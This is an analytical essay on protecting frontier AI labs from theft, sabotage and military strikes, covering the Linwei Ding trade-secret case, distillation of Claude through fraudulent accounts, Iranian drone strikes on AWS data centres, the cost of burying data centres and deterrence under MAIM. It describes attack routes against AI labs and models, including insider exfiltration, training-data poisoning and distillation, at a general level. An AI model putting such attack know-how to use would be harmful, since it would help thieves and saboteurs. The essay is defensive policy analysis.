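In the best documented recent case of AI theft, an employee took documents rather than model weights, and he did not break in to get them. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to details of the systems on which the company trains its models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between about May 2022 and April 2023. He uploaded it to his personal account on Google's cloud service.

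The pages described Google's custom AI chips, its network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job with one Chinese start-up and founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told investors he could adapt Google's technology to build an AI supercomputer. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

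On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but he let the trade-secret convictions stand.

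NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Ding was sentenced on 1 September to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction, and Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

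In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, along with three firms linked to MiraclePlus. American officials say the programme gave Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry says the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen secrets.

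The rulings so far establish that Ding stole, but not that he acted as an agent of a state. His method is still relevant because state spies could recruit an employee with the same access. A guard at the door would have seen nothing unusual. An air gap would have blocked the upload, though Ding could still have memorised or written down some of what he read.

Even the record of who entered the building was unreliable. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, citing the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reports prosecutors' claim that Ding had an intern use his identity card while he was in China, so that he would appear to be in the office. A rule that two authorised people must always be present, as in the SL5 draft, would make such deception harder.

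### Why ideas leak more easily than files

Ding took documents, but research secrets can leak without any documents being taken. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extended RAND's security levels from weights to research secrets, which they call algorithmic insights. They consulted 20 experts, who gave most of their input at a workshop in May 2025.

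They list 44 ways to steal an insight. Most also apply to weights, but six are new:

- watching or listening from outside a workplace
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over somebody's shoulder
- drawing secrets out of employees in conversation
- getting them from former employees
- tampering with training data so that a model later gives secrets away

Five of the six depend on people being able to see, hear, remember or repeat an idea, but nobody can read or recite a trillion numbers.

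How hard an insight is to protect depends on its size, how many people need it, where it is kept, and how much outsiders can work out from the finished product. Being valuable doesn't make an insight harder to steal. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is simple enough that workshop participants thought such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A custom training system is harder to steal because it may need tens of thousands of lines of code.

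The experts rated some routes as feasible even for amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. They were most worried about human sources. An employee can give a secret away to a spy without realising it, and technical controls can do little to prevent it.

Stolen ideas may be worth a lot. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, the same result takes an eighth of the computing power after two years. A rival who steals a training method, rather than a single model, can use it in every model he builds if he has the chips, data and engineers. But an idea can go out of date, or another lab may discover it independently within weeks.

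Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think labs can reduce the risk, mainly with compartments. At the strictest of their five levels, people may work on the most protected insights only in approved places and may not travel freely. They may have to live on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This sounds a lot like Los Alamos, except that these rules would forbid Oppenheimer's colloquium.

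That colloquium existed because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. AI researchers do too, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that separating them would be particularly hard. Their experts also disagreed about soundproofing and radio shielding for buildings. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence agencies thought them essential against a state.

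Even a lab that paid for the strictest level of security would have to let some people know its best ideas. That level adds government-style clearances, but a determined believer may pass the check if he has never told anyone his beliefs. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, had a pass to the secret atomic bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

### A notebook and a terabyte

A slow network connection of the kind the SL5 draft proposes would delay the theft of model weights far more than the theft of documents, because weights are so much larger. If Ding's 2,000 pages had contained only plain text, at 3,000 characters a page, they would come to about 6 megabytes, which could pass through a connection of 100 kilobits per second in eight minutes. The weights of a trillion-parameter model would need about two and a half years.

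Isolation therefore has a much better chance of protecting weights than of protecting secrets a physicist can memorize, because guards can search an insider for a drive.

Researchers can also send a model questions through a controlled connection without being able to copy its weights. Los Alamos had no such arrangement, since Fuchs could not improve the design of the bomb without knowing it.

These differences make the Los Alamos record too pessimistic as a guide to the theft of weights, but only if the lab keeps the file in one controlled place. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers copies of the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them online without needing to break into Meta's systems.

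A failure would also do more damage. The Soviet Union received its stolen designs in pieces and then spent years turning them into a bomb, whereas a rival with enough chips could start using stolen weights almost at once. It could also learn some of the methods used to make the model from the weights. A defence that stops 19 attempts out of 20 might be respectable for research secrets, most of which lose their value with time. It could still be inadequate for the weights of a model that can automate AI research, because a rival would need to steal them only once.

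### Copying a model by asking it questions

Unlike Los Alamos, AI companies sell access to what they build. A rival can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method researchers call distillation. This does not give the rival the original weights, but it can reproduce some of the model's abilities. RAND includes model extraction in its lists of attacks.

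Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had done this on a large scale. It said they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The average of about 670 exchanges per account is not obviously suspicious for a business customer. Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's figures or tell how much the copied answers improved the Chinese models.

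Fences, guards and air gaps around the training site don't prevent distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers, because the company sells those answers to customers. Companies can check who their customers are, look for suspicious patterns of use and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, but these measures only make copying harder. Some ideas leak even without distillation. Once companies began selling reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, competitors could see that the approach worked and try to develop their own version.

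A lab can close this route only by keeping the model from the public. That may be acceptable for a model meant mainly to automate the lab's own research, the case the SL5 draft mostly covers. Withholding a model would be much harder for a company that depends on sales, and the rival can still copy any weaker model the company sells.

### Why the public record is thin

Known cases may understate how often states steal AI secrets, because spying can stay hidden from the public for decades, as it did at Los Alamos. The FBI learned about Hall in the early 1950s, but he refused to confess, and the government would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet cables. The public heard of him in the mid-1990s, when the government released the cables. The FBI discovered in 1955 that Seborer had been a spy. Gibson (2025) notes in *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* that his role became public only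 in 2019.

Soviet cables mention other sources inside the bomb project whom nobody has yet identified. In the summer of 1944, a stranger left a package of secret documents about the project at the Soviet consulate in New York. Soviet intelligence wanted to recruit him but never found out who he was.

Fuchs spied at Los Alamos but did not confess until January 1950, so someone looking for public cases of espionage there in 1948 would not have found his. Unnamed insiders claim that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights, which may be just as hard to confirm or refute today because a lab that has lost its weights may not know or may not want to say.

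Successful defences are missing from the record too. If a spy service decided that stealing a well-isolated lab's weights would take too long, there would be no arrest or trial. The public cases, like Ding's, come disproportionately from places where protection failed and somebody later noticed.

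## Can a large AI data centre be built to survive a military strike?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to be able to disable any frontier AI project, partly because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. These fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. A state could bury its data centre instead, but they say this could take three to five times as long as standard construction and push the total cost into the "several hundreds of billions" of dollars. They give no source or calculation for these claims.

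The claim about missiles is probably right in practice, and the one about time is plausible. The cost looks too high for a site of today's size. But even a cheap, quickly built bunker would be vulnerable because a large data centre needs power and cooling equipment on the surface. Drone attacks in 2026 showed how much damage an attacker can do to an ordinary site.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

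On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) directly, and another came down near a site in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, an industry body, as saying this was the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

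AWS divides each of its regions into at least three zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so a region can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones at once. Several large banks, two payment firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption.

Explosions caused only part of the damage when Iran struck Amazon's data centres. In WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), AWS describes structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from firefighting. The Bahrain zone failed because of a local power problem.

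The outages lasted much longer than the attacks. In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain and with it the whole region (The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-availability zones services are designed to withstand" (The National, *Amazon Web Services unable to restore Bahrain data network knocked out*, 2026). Most customers had already moved to other regions, but Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some data is permanently lost. AWS was still replacing equipment in the UAE and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

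Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS ran work for the American military there. AWS declined to comment. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* suggests that Iran also wanted to punish American companies and their customers in the Gulf, and to threaten further attacks. About a month after the first strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets.

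These sites served cloud customers rather than training frontier models. An AI lab might recover more slowly than a bank did. The bank could restore a backup on servers in another country, but a lab in the middle of a training run would need another enormous cluster of chips, and few such clusters exist.

### What the Gulf and the United States did next

The UAE had planned a single 10-square-mile, 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. It is now likely to build a network of sites across the country instead, according to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). Officials are considering putting some sites underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The new plans include drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, spare power and cooling, and probably blast-resistant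 concrete.

Construction of the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is expected to continue with some changes to protect it from air attack. In April, Iran's armed forces had published a video naming it as a possible target. Reuters could not establish what the wider changes would cost or how long they would take. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was going as planned.

American operators have reacted more modestly. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that enquiries to a security contractor have surged and that some operators are building their own electrical substations. As of April, the Trump administration had shown no sign of wanting new security rules for data centres. Brian Levine, a former federal prosecutor, said there was little a data centre could do about a bomb dropped by an F-16.

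Insurers may care about the risk of a military strike before governments do. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026), Joe Dominguez, who runs the power company Constellation, asked who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy. Even a $50,000 drone would cost only 1/400,000 as much as the facility.

### A data centre is more than its chips

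Chips stop working if they lose power or cooling. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling its cooling systems, transformers or generators.

The computing equipment at Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, can draw an estimated 946 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average (Epoch AI, *Colossus 2*, 2026). Some of the power comes from gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. A missile that hit the turbines could therefore shut down much of the site without touching the data centre itself.

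Transformers reduce the high voltage of power lines to a level the equipment can use. Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, so an owner without spares could wait a long time for replacements. Many data centres also need water for cooling, and some large ones use up to 5 million gallons a day, according to the Modern War Institute.

A data centre that answers customers' questions can't serve them if its network cables are cut. A lab could still keep training a model without outside links if the staff and training data were already on site.

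Cooling is the hardest part to hide. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which has to be released outdoors. Colossus 2 uses rows of chillers and huge arrays of fans beside its buildings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) explains that researchers sometimes estimate a site's computing power from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. A military planner could use the same images to choose targets.

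### Drones and saboteurs

Above-ground sites already have some protection against attackers on the ground. John Bekisz, a security consultant, says in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) that data centres use vehicle barriers, blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Operators have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives, but missiles have "not been the top priority".

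Jammers, drone interceptors and stronger roofs would raise the cost of a frontier site, but probably not by much. Epoch puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion, so spending $1 billion on such defences would add less than 3 percent. Spare transformers and chillers would also be useful, whether a drone, a saboteur or an accident had destroyed the originals.

Brookings warns that these measures may still fail against a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones, or against an attack on the power supply. They are affordable protection against a terrorist group or a small attack, but cannot guarantee that a site keeps running. Distance also helps protect most American and Chinese data centres, which are deep inside their own countries, where a drone launched from abroad would have trouble reaching them.

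### Conventional missiles

Air defences can probably shoot down some hypersonic missiles, but an above-ground data centre would still be hard to protect from them. In May 2023, Ukraine said it had used an American Patriot battery to shoot down a Kinzhal, a Russian missile that Moscow calls hypersonic. But a data centre is large and cannot move, so an attacker can fire many missiles at it and needs only a few to get through.

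Suppose a defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each missile, independent of the others. It would stop every missile in a group of ten about 35 percent of the time, and every missile in a group of twenty about 12 percent of the time. A real defence could do better or worse, but the attacker can usually add missiles, and the defender's interceptors may run out.

Jesse Marks, a writer quoted by Jones, argues that a data centre is no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than an oil refinery or a desalination plant. Gulf states have long defended those, so they could extend the same air defences to data centres, which might be much cheaper than buying a new system for each site. But some attacks got through the existing defences in 2026. The National lists an aluminium producer in the UAE and Qatar's state energy company among the businesses that suffered longer-term damage.

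Blast-resistant concrete could protect the chips from a near miss or flying debris. It would do little to protect the cooling fans, which need open air, or power lines outside the walls. A state might reasonably pay for air defence to limit the damage from a regional enemy like Iran. Against a great power with a large missile force, the same defence would mainly force the attacker to use more missiles.

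### How long would burial take?

Burying a data centre is the obvious way to try to protect it from conventional missiles, and companies have put data centres underground for years. Most of these projects reuse old mines, caves and military shelters, according to *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026). One, called Pionen, occupies a civil defence bunker from 1943 about 100 feet below Stockholm. In Pennsylvania, Iron Mountain rents out 330,000 square feet of data centre space in a former limestone mine.

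These sites are much smaller than a frontier AI campus. Modern War Institute says a traditional data centre could need upwards of 20 megawatts. It would take 47 sites of that size to match Colossus 2, which is no longer the largest campus. In November 2026, Epoch AI ranked a New Carlisle site used by Amazon and Anthropic as the largest, at about 1,037 megawatts, and expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that about 80 percent of its figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, an error far too small to explain the difference in size.

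There is no public record of a buried gigawatt data centre, so the claim that burial takes three to five times as long can only be checked indirectly. Larry Hall, who sells bunkers in Kansas, told Jones that an underground data centre would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. On his figures, burial might take up to about twice as long, or somewhat more. But Hall has a commercial reason to be optimistic, and his clients mostly want small facilities.

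Burial looks worse when compared with Colossus 2, which was built unusually fast. Workers began clearing land beside an existing building at the end of February 2025, and the site had 239 megawatts by October and 946 by mid-June 2026. If a buried site took three to five times those fifteen and a half months, it would take about four to six and a half years. That seems plausible for excavating and equipping something nobody has built before.

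A delay of that length matters a great deal because the computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a site designed to match the largest at its planned opening, but finished two years late, would have about a tenth of the capacity of the largest site by then. The builder could narrow the gap by buying the newest chips just before opening, but adding power and cooling would be harder. Colossus 2 quadrupled its capacity in eight months partly by putting more machinery outdoors. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that a bunker would be very hard to adapt to ten times as many chips.

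### How much would it cost?

Hall puts the price of underground space in the United States at more than $2,000 per square foot, which he says is twice the cost of building above ground. Power, cooling and servers cost extra. PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026) cites an average of about $10.7 million per megawatt for ordinary data centre construction in 2025, excluding chips. At that rate, building Colossus 2 would account for about $10 billion of its $35.8 billion cost.

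The table combines these figures. The "Above ground" column applies Colossus 2's total cost per megawatt to larger sites. The other two columns show the cost if burial makes construction two or five times as expensive but doesn't change the price of the chips.

| Site | Above ground | Construction costs twice as much | Construction costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (946 MW) | $36 billion | $46 billion | $76 billion |
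| Microsoft's planned Wisconsin site (2,263 MW) | $86 billion | $110 billion | $180 billion |
| A 5,000 MW campus | $190 billion | $240 billion | $400 billion |

"Several hundreds of billions" is therefore too high for burying a site the size of Colossus 2, unless the work costs far more than five times as much as normal. It could be right for a 5-gigawatt campus, but much of the money would go on chips that the owner would need anyway. Hendrycks and colleagues do not give the size of the site. A superpower that thought its survival was at stake could probably pay for any of the sites in the table, so the high cost is only weak evidence that nobody will try.

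### The heat has to come out somewhere

Floor space is a smaller obstacle than one might expect. An AI rack can use more than 100 kilowatts, so Colossus 2's 946 megawatts could power at most about 9,500 such racks. If each needed 30 square feet, including aisles, they would fit in the space Iron Mountain rents out in its old mine.

Cool rock helps a small underground data centre shed heat, but it could not absorb a gigawatt of heat for long. A block of limestone 100 metres on each side would warm by about 10 degrees Celsius in less than seven hours, even if the heat spread evenly. In reality it would spread slowly, and the rock nearest the machines would heat up first. To keep the machines from overheating, the operators would need to carry the heat to the surface or to a large body of water, through pipes or shafts that an attacker could find.

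Supplying power is a similar problem. Commercial bunkers can generate their own, and Hall told Semafor that one could run for at least a few years. But diesel generators would burn well over 5 million litres of fuel a day to supply Colossus 2's chips. A buried nuclear power station could last much longer, but it would be another huge underground construction project and would produce its own heat to get rid of.

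Depth does not guarantee protection for the chips either. Hall's company builds bunkers 200 feet down, with concrete walls nine feet thick. Jonas Mureika, a physicist, told Semafor that a missile hitting them directly, or landing within about 1,000 feet, would still damage them. Great powers also have weapons designed to penetrate rock and concrete before exploding. The United States used them in 2025 against Fordow, an Iranian uranium plant inside a mountain. A deeper site under harder rock might survive such weapons, but its cooling outlets and power lines would remain easier targets.

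Hendrycks and colleagues add that a rival could sabotage a bunker during its long construction, recruit insiders or hack it once it was running. The rival could also threaten something else the owner values.

### What partial hardening would change

A great power could still disable a large site that had drone defences, thick walls and some air defence, but it would need more or better weapons, and the site might recover sooner. If the chips survived in a protected hall, the owner would need to replace only what stood outside. At Colossus 2, workers installed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts, within little more than six months of clearing the land. An owner with spare equipment could perhaps reopen part of a damaged site faster than that, though the attacker could strike again.

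Protecting the chips matters for MAIM because a rival may need to stop a project for years rather than weeks. If the chips survive, a strike that would have ended the project could only delay it, even if the site is no harder to hit.

Smaller sites are a more serious exception. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, a data centre of about 70 megawatts could match the computing capacity of the world's largest in August 2024. It would produce less than a tenth of the heat of Colossus 2 and need far less excavation. It could not keep up in training the largest new models, but a government might use it to keep a finished model running after losing its main site.

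## Which protections against theft also block sabotage or strikes?

A great power with enough missiles can disable a large AI site above ground, and it can probably cut off the power and cooling of a buried one. Locks, searches and isolated networks do not prevent such attacks, but they limit what a rival can do without missiles, because a saboteur often needs the same access as a thief.

Strict protection against theft therefore preserves the threat that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on, but mainly in its most dangerous form, because a rival that can no longer hack a site or recruit its staff can still bomb it.

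### What each measure does to each attack

The table rates twelve measures, each added alone to a site with ordinary commercial security. The columns follow the escalation ladder of Hendrycks and colleagues. Theft of weights has a separate column because a measure can stop copying and still leave a project easy to damage. A dash means little or no difference. Nobody has published tests that compare these measures, so the ratings are judgements based on how each one works.

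| Measure | Stealing weights | Spying | Covert sabotage | Open cyberattack | Kinetic strike | Wider hostilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | Much harder | – | – | – | – | – |
| Radio shielding | Harder | Harder | – | – | – | – |
| Windowless rooms | – | Harder | – | – | – | – |
| Air gap | Much harder | Harder | Much harder | Much harder | – | – |
| Staff vetting | Harder | Harder | Harder | – | – | – |
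| Two-person rule | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | – | – |
| Perimeter guards | Harder | Harder | Harder | – | – | – |
| Encrypted chips | Much harder | Harder | Harder | – | – | – |
| Burial | – | Harder | – | – | Harder | – |
| Secret location | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | Harder | – |
| All weights in one place | Harder | – | – | Easier | Easier | – |
| Remote site | Harder | Harder | Harder | – | Easier | – |

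The last column contains only dashes because wider hostilities include attacks on many data centres at once and threats against targets unrelated to AI, such as ports and oil refineries, which a lab can't protect by securing its own building.

### Measures that only keep things in

A cap on outgoing data can make a large model take years to copy, but it does almost nothing against sabotage, because a harmful program is small and comes in rather than going out. The cap doesn't stop ordinary spying either. RAND notes in its report on protecting research secrets that they can leak through channels that carry very little data, such as conversations or visible screens.

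Radio shielding and windowless, soundproof rooms hinder eavesdroppers but do little to protect equipment from attack. The shielding would weaken a radio pulse aimed at the racks from outside, but it wouldn't protect outdoor chillers and transformers.

A lab that relied only on these three measures would not block any of the ways its rivals could stop its work. It would also protect its weights badly, because an employee could still carry them out on a drive. RAND warns that extra protection against one kind of theft does not make up for a gap in the defences against another. A lab that fears a top spy service therefore has to control who and what gets in, and those controls also hinder saboteurs.

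### Measures that stop saboteurs along with thieves

An air gap blocks remote hackers, whether they intend theft or sabotage. They can't fetch the weights, read internal messages, interfere with a training run or delete the lab's code. The protection isn't absolute, as Natanz showed, and RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes digital access to air-gapped networks. An air gap also doesn't cover employees' phones and home computers, from which a spy may still learn a good deal.

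Vetting, guards and the two-person rule can block sabotage as well as theft because they limit what people can do inside the site. An employee working for a foreign state could copy a file or corrupt one, and good vetting might catch him before he did either. Guards keep out intruders whether they plan to steal or to sabotage. The two-person rule stops an employee from acting alone. It can also stop a hacker who has stolen one person's login if software enforces joint approval of sensitive commands, as Thiergart and colleagues propose.

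The chips in the SL5 draft would keep a model encrypted except inside the processor, which would stop an attacker from reading it. They would also run only code that the lab had approved and digitally signed, making it harder to alter the model's training unnoticed. But an attacker who controlled the surrounding machines could still switch them off or delete the encrypted files, so the chips would offer little protection against an overt cyberattack.

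Thiergart and colleagues want this overlap. They expect states to try both to steal advanced AI and to stop rivals from building it, so they aim to keep models intact and usable as well as secret. Some of their rules address sabotage more than the theft of weights. For instance, new training data must wait in a separate area while software screens it for material planted to corrupt the model, and people review what the software flags.

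RAND's security levels deal only with theft, but they include vetting, guards and a completely isolated network. A lab that followed them only to stop thieves would also keep out many saboteurs.

Strict protection against theft can occasionally help a saboteur. At SL5, RAND puts security well ahead of keeping the system running. Staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault, and nobody can recover a lost encryption key. An attacker might also trigger chips that erase their data when they detect tampering. Thiergart and colleagues envisage encryption devices that shut the link between sites if they fail, and have yet to settle what spare equipment the lab would need. These rules make sense if the lab would rather stop work than risk a theft. But a rival who wants to stop the work may be satisfied with a failed theft that does so, although he would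 first have to get close enough to cause the stoppage.

### Measures that make a strike harder

Burying a data center mainly protects its chips from missiles. It does little against theft, because a thief can still get in through the door or the network, though it hides the layout from satellites and weakens stray radio signals.

Keeping a site's location secret would hinder almost every attack, because attackers generally have to find a site before they can rob, sabotage or bomb it. A large data centre probably couldn't stay hidden for long, since a gigawatt of heat is hard to conceal, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to help detect sites that a state has not declared. A small site that only runs a finished model would have a better chance of staying hidden.

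Neither RAND nor Thiergart and colleagues require either measure for SL5, so a lab can adopt the strictest published protections for its weights without weakening a rival's threat to bomb it.

### Measures that make a strike easier

RAND wants labs to keep weights on a limited number of closely controlled systems, and the SL5 draft's rules for weight enclaves encourage labs to train each model in one place. A military planner then has fewer places to hit, and a hacker who got in could delete a larger share of the copies.

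A remote compound like Los Alamos would also make theft harder while leaving a lab open to strikes. Strangers are easier to notice in a small desert town than in a city, and spies have fewer chances to meet employees. But a missile strike there would endanger fewer bystanders, so a government might find it easier to order and to justify afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a superintelligence project in a desert compound would be both visible and open to attack.

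### Upgrading a one-gigawatt campus

An imaginary campus on the edge of a large city draws one gigawatt of power. It trains a model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and has an internet connection of 100 gigabits per second. It has the same kinds of passwords, locks and guards as a commercial data centre.

**With no special protection**, a thief who reached the weights and had the whole connection to himself could copy the model in 80 seconds. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judges that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and this campus would be an easy target. A rival state can also spy on the lab, quietly damage its work, attack its computers openly or bomb it. Criminals and terrorist groups could do some of these too.

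To keep the model's weights from being stolen, a lab can limit outgoing data from the machines that hold them to 100 kilobits per second, shield the racks and search everyone who leaves for drives. At that rate, copying the model over the network would take about two and a half years. These measures stop most thieves, though an insider could still get a drive past the search. A rival can still break into the researchers' computers, learn their methods, interfere with training and delete code, and it keeps every other way of stopping the project.

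Next, the lab disconnects its internal network from the internet and installs chips that run only signed code. This blocks most attacks by criminal gangs and weaker states, which usually depend on remote access. A major state now needs an employee or supplier to bring something inside, or has to plant harmful material in the lab's future training data. The second route could stay open for a long time. Thiergart and colleagues say that reliably detecting such material is an unsolved research problem and that today's best defences are not good enough against skilled attackers.

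A lab can keep out most spies and saboteurs by vetting its staff, forbidding anyone to work alone with the weights, posting armed guards and inspecting equipment before installing it. A top state might still succeed occasionally, since even SL5 would not stop all of its top-priority operations, but it couldn't count on succeeding. It could still rely on attacks from outside the site, either on the power supply or with missiles.

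A lab could build its next campus in the desert, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest city, house its staff there and keep all its weights on site. Spies would have more trouble reaching employees, but a strike would be easier because one attack on the site could destroy the chips and every copy of the model.

**Burying the computers.** Finally, the lab puts the computer halls underground. This is the first step that makes a missile strike harder. A rival could still destroy the chillers and power lines on the surface, but the chips might survive, and the lab could reopen once it had replaced that equipment.

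A lab trying to stop theft has good reasons to isolate its network and vet its staff, and perhaps to move somewhere remote, but it has little reason to put its facilities underground. Theft protection therefore affects missile strikes less than any other attack on the ladder.

### Losing the lower steps of the ladder

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, gives three reasons why the milder steps are useful. They give the target a chance to back down before anything worse happens. They let an attacker who doubts that a mild measure will work try it and find out whether a stronger one is needed. Each step also shows a little more determination, so the target may believe the attacker's later, more serious threats.

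Suppose a rival suspects that the imaginary campus is working towards superintelligence. If the campus is poorly protected, the rival can spoil a training run, wait to see whether the lab changes course, and then spoil another. With strict theft protection in place, the rival might have to choose between bombing a foreign company's data centre and doing nothing. Many governments that would readily authorise sabotage would hesitate to bomb the data centre, because the victim could treat the attack as the start of a war.

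A threat deters only if the target thinks the other side would carry it out, and a government is less likely to risk war over a project it merely distrusts than over one it expects to be fatal. If theft protection keeps a rival from learning how dangerous a project is, the lab may guess that the rival is unlikely to strike, and continue. Theft protection can therefore weaken deterrence even though the rival's missiles work as well as before.

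A top rival state might keep a secret way into the campus, such as a well-placed employee, but it would have trouble using that access as a threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the people behind an AI project believe that going ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. The lab would close the way in if the rival revealed it, but might think itself safe if the rival kept quiet. A lab with poor security is easier to deter, since everyone knows that a capable state could get in somehow.

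### How much was covert sabotage worth?

This argument assumes that covert sabotage could have stopped the project, which MIRI doubts. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice interference long before the run ends. They can return to the last good version and lose only the work done since. Damaging the chips would also be difficult, because a large project may use several types of hardware in different places, and the operators could turn the power off once they noticed the attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

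If the imaginary campus lost 11 percent of its chips and the rest worked at their usual speed, a six-month training run would take about three weeks longer. That delay would hardly be enough to defeat a bid for dominance.

*Refining MAIM* also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act out a race between the United States and China. Both sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly. The projects slowed but continued, and the paper's author had yet to see a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that the sample is small. A game's result also depends heavily on what its designers assume about sabotage.

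If MIRI is right, covert sabotage can slow a project but can't reliably end it, so a rival loses less when theft protection blocks sabotage than it would if sabotage could. The ability to slow a project may still be valuable. A delay of a few weeks could matter a great deal between two countries that are only months apart, and the lab would learn from repeated damage that its rival objected.

### What a rival can reach outside the fence

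A defender of strict security could reply that a rival would still have options milder than a missile strike against a sealed campus. The campus needs electricity, and the escalation ladder includes cyberattacks on power plants one step below physical strikes. The SL5 draft would let a power company's control room stay outside the secure rooms, because it would normally have no access to the lab's protected network.

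The possibility of a cyberattack on the power supply is the best reason to doubt that theft protection leaves rivals with only missiles. Such an attack could stop the campus without killing anyone or destroying its chips, and the operators might at first take it for an accident. It is less certain how long this option will last. The SL5 draft doesn't settle how far a lab must isolate shared power and cooling. From its third security level upwards, RAND wants labs to monitor and secure their whole supply chain, including "the air conditioners". A lab with its own power station could also put the station's controls on an isolated network.

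The damage from a power cut is also harder to confine to the AI project than the damage from a spoiled training run. If the campus shares a grid with a city, the attack may cut off homes and hospitals, and the victim may see it as an attack on the country rather than on one AI project. If the campus has its own power station, the damage is easier to contain, but the lab can protect the station more easily. A rival would probably find a power cut most useful against a campus with a separate but poorly defended power supply.

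A rival could also target supplies of new equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a powerful state could cut off deliveries of the most advanced AI hardware for months or even years, because its supply chains are so easy to disrupt. Locks at the campus would not prevent this. A blockade can be much less violent than a strike, and it would hinder a lab that wants ever larger clusters. But it works slowly and affects future campuses far more than an existing one that already has its chips, so it would be of little use against a lab that expected to finish within weeks.

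A rival can also threaten something unrelated to AI, such as the victim's trade or military bases. MIRI uses a distinction from deterrence theory between denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, and punishment, which persuades it that success will bring unacceptable losses elsewhere. Denial is often more stable and less likely to escalate. If theft protection makes a project hard to sabotage, a rival that won't bomb it has to rely more on punishment. The rival can still threaten unrelated targets, but Hendrycks and colleagues put that threat on the top step of their escalation ladder, above a strike on a single data centre.

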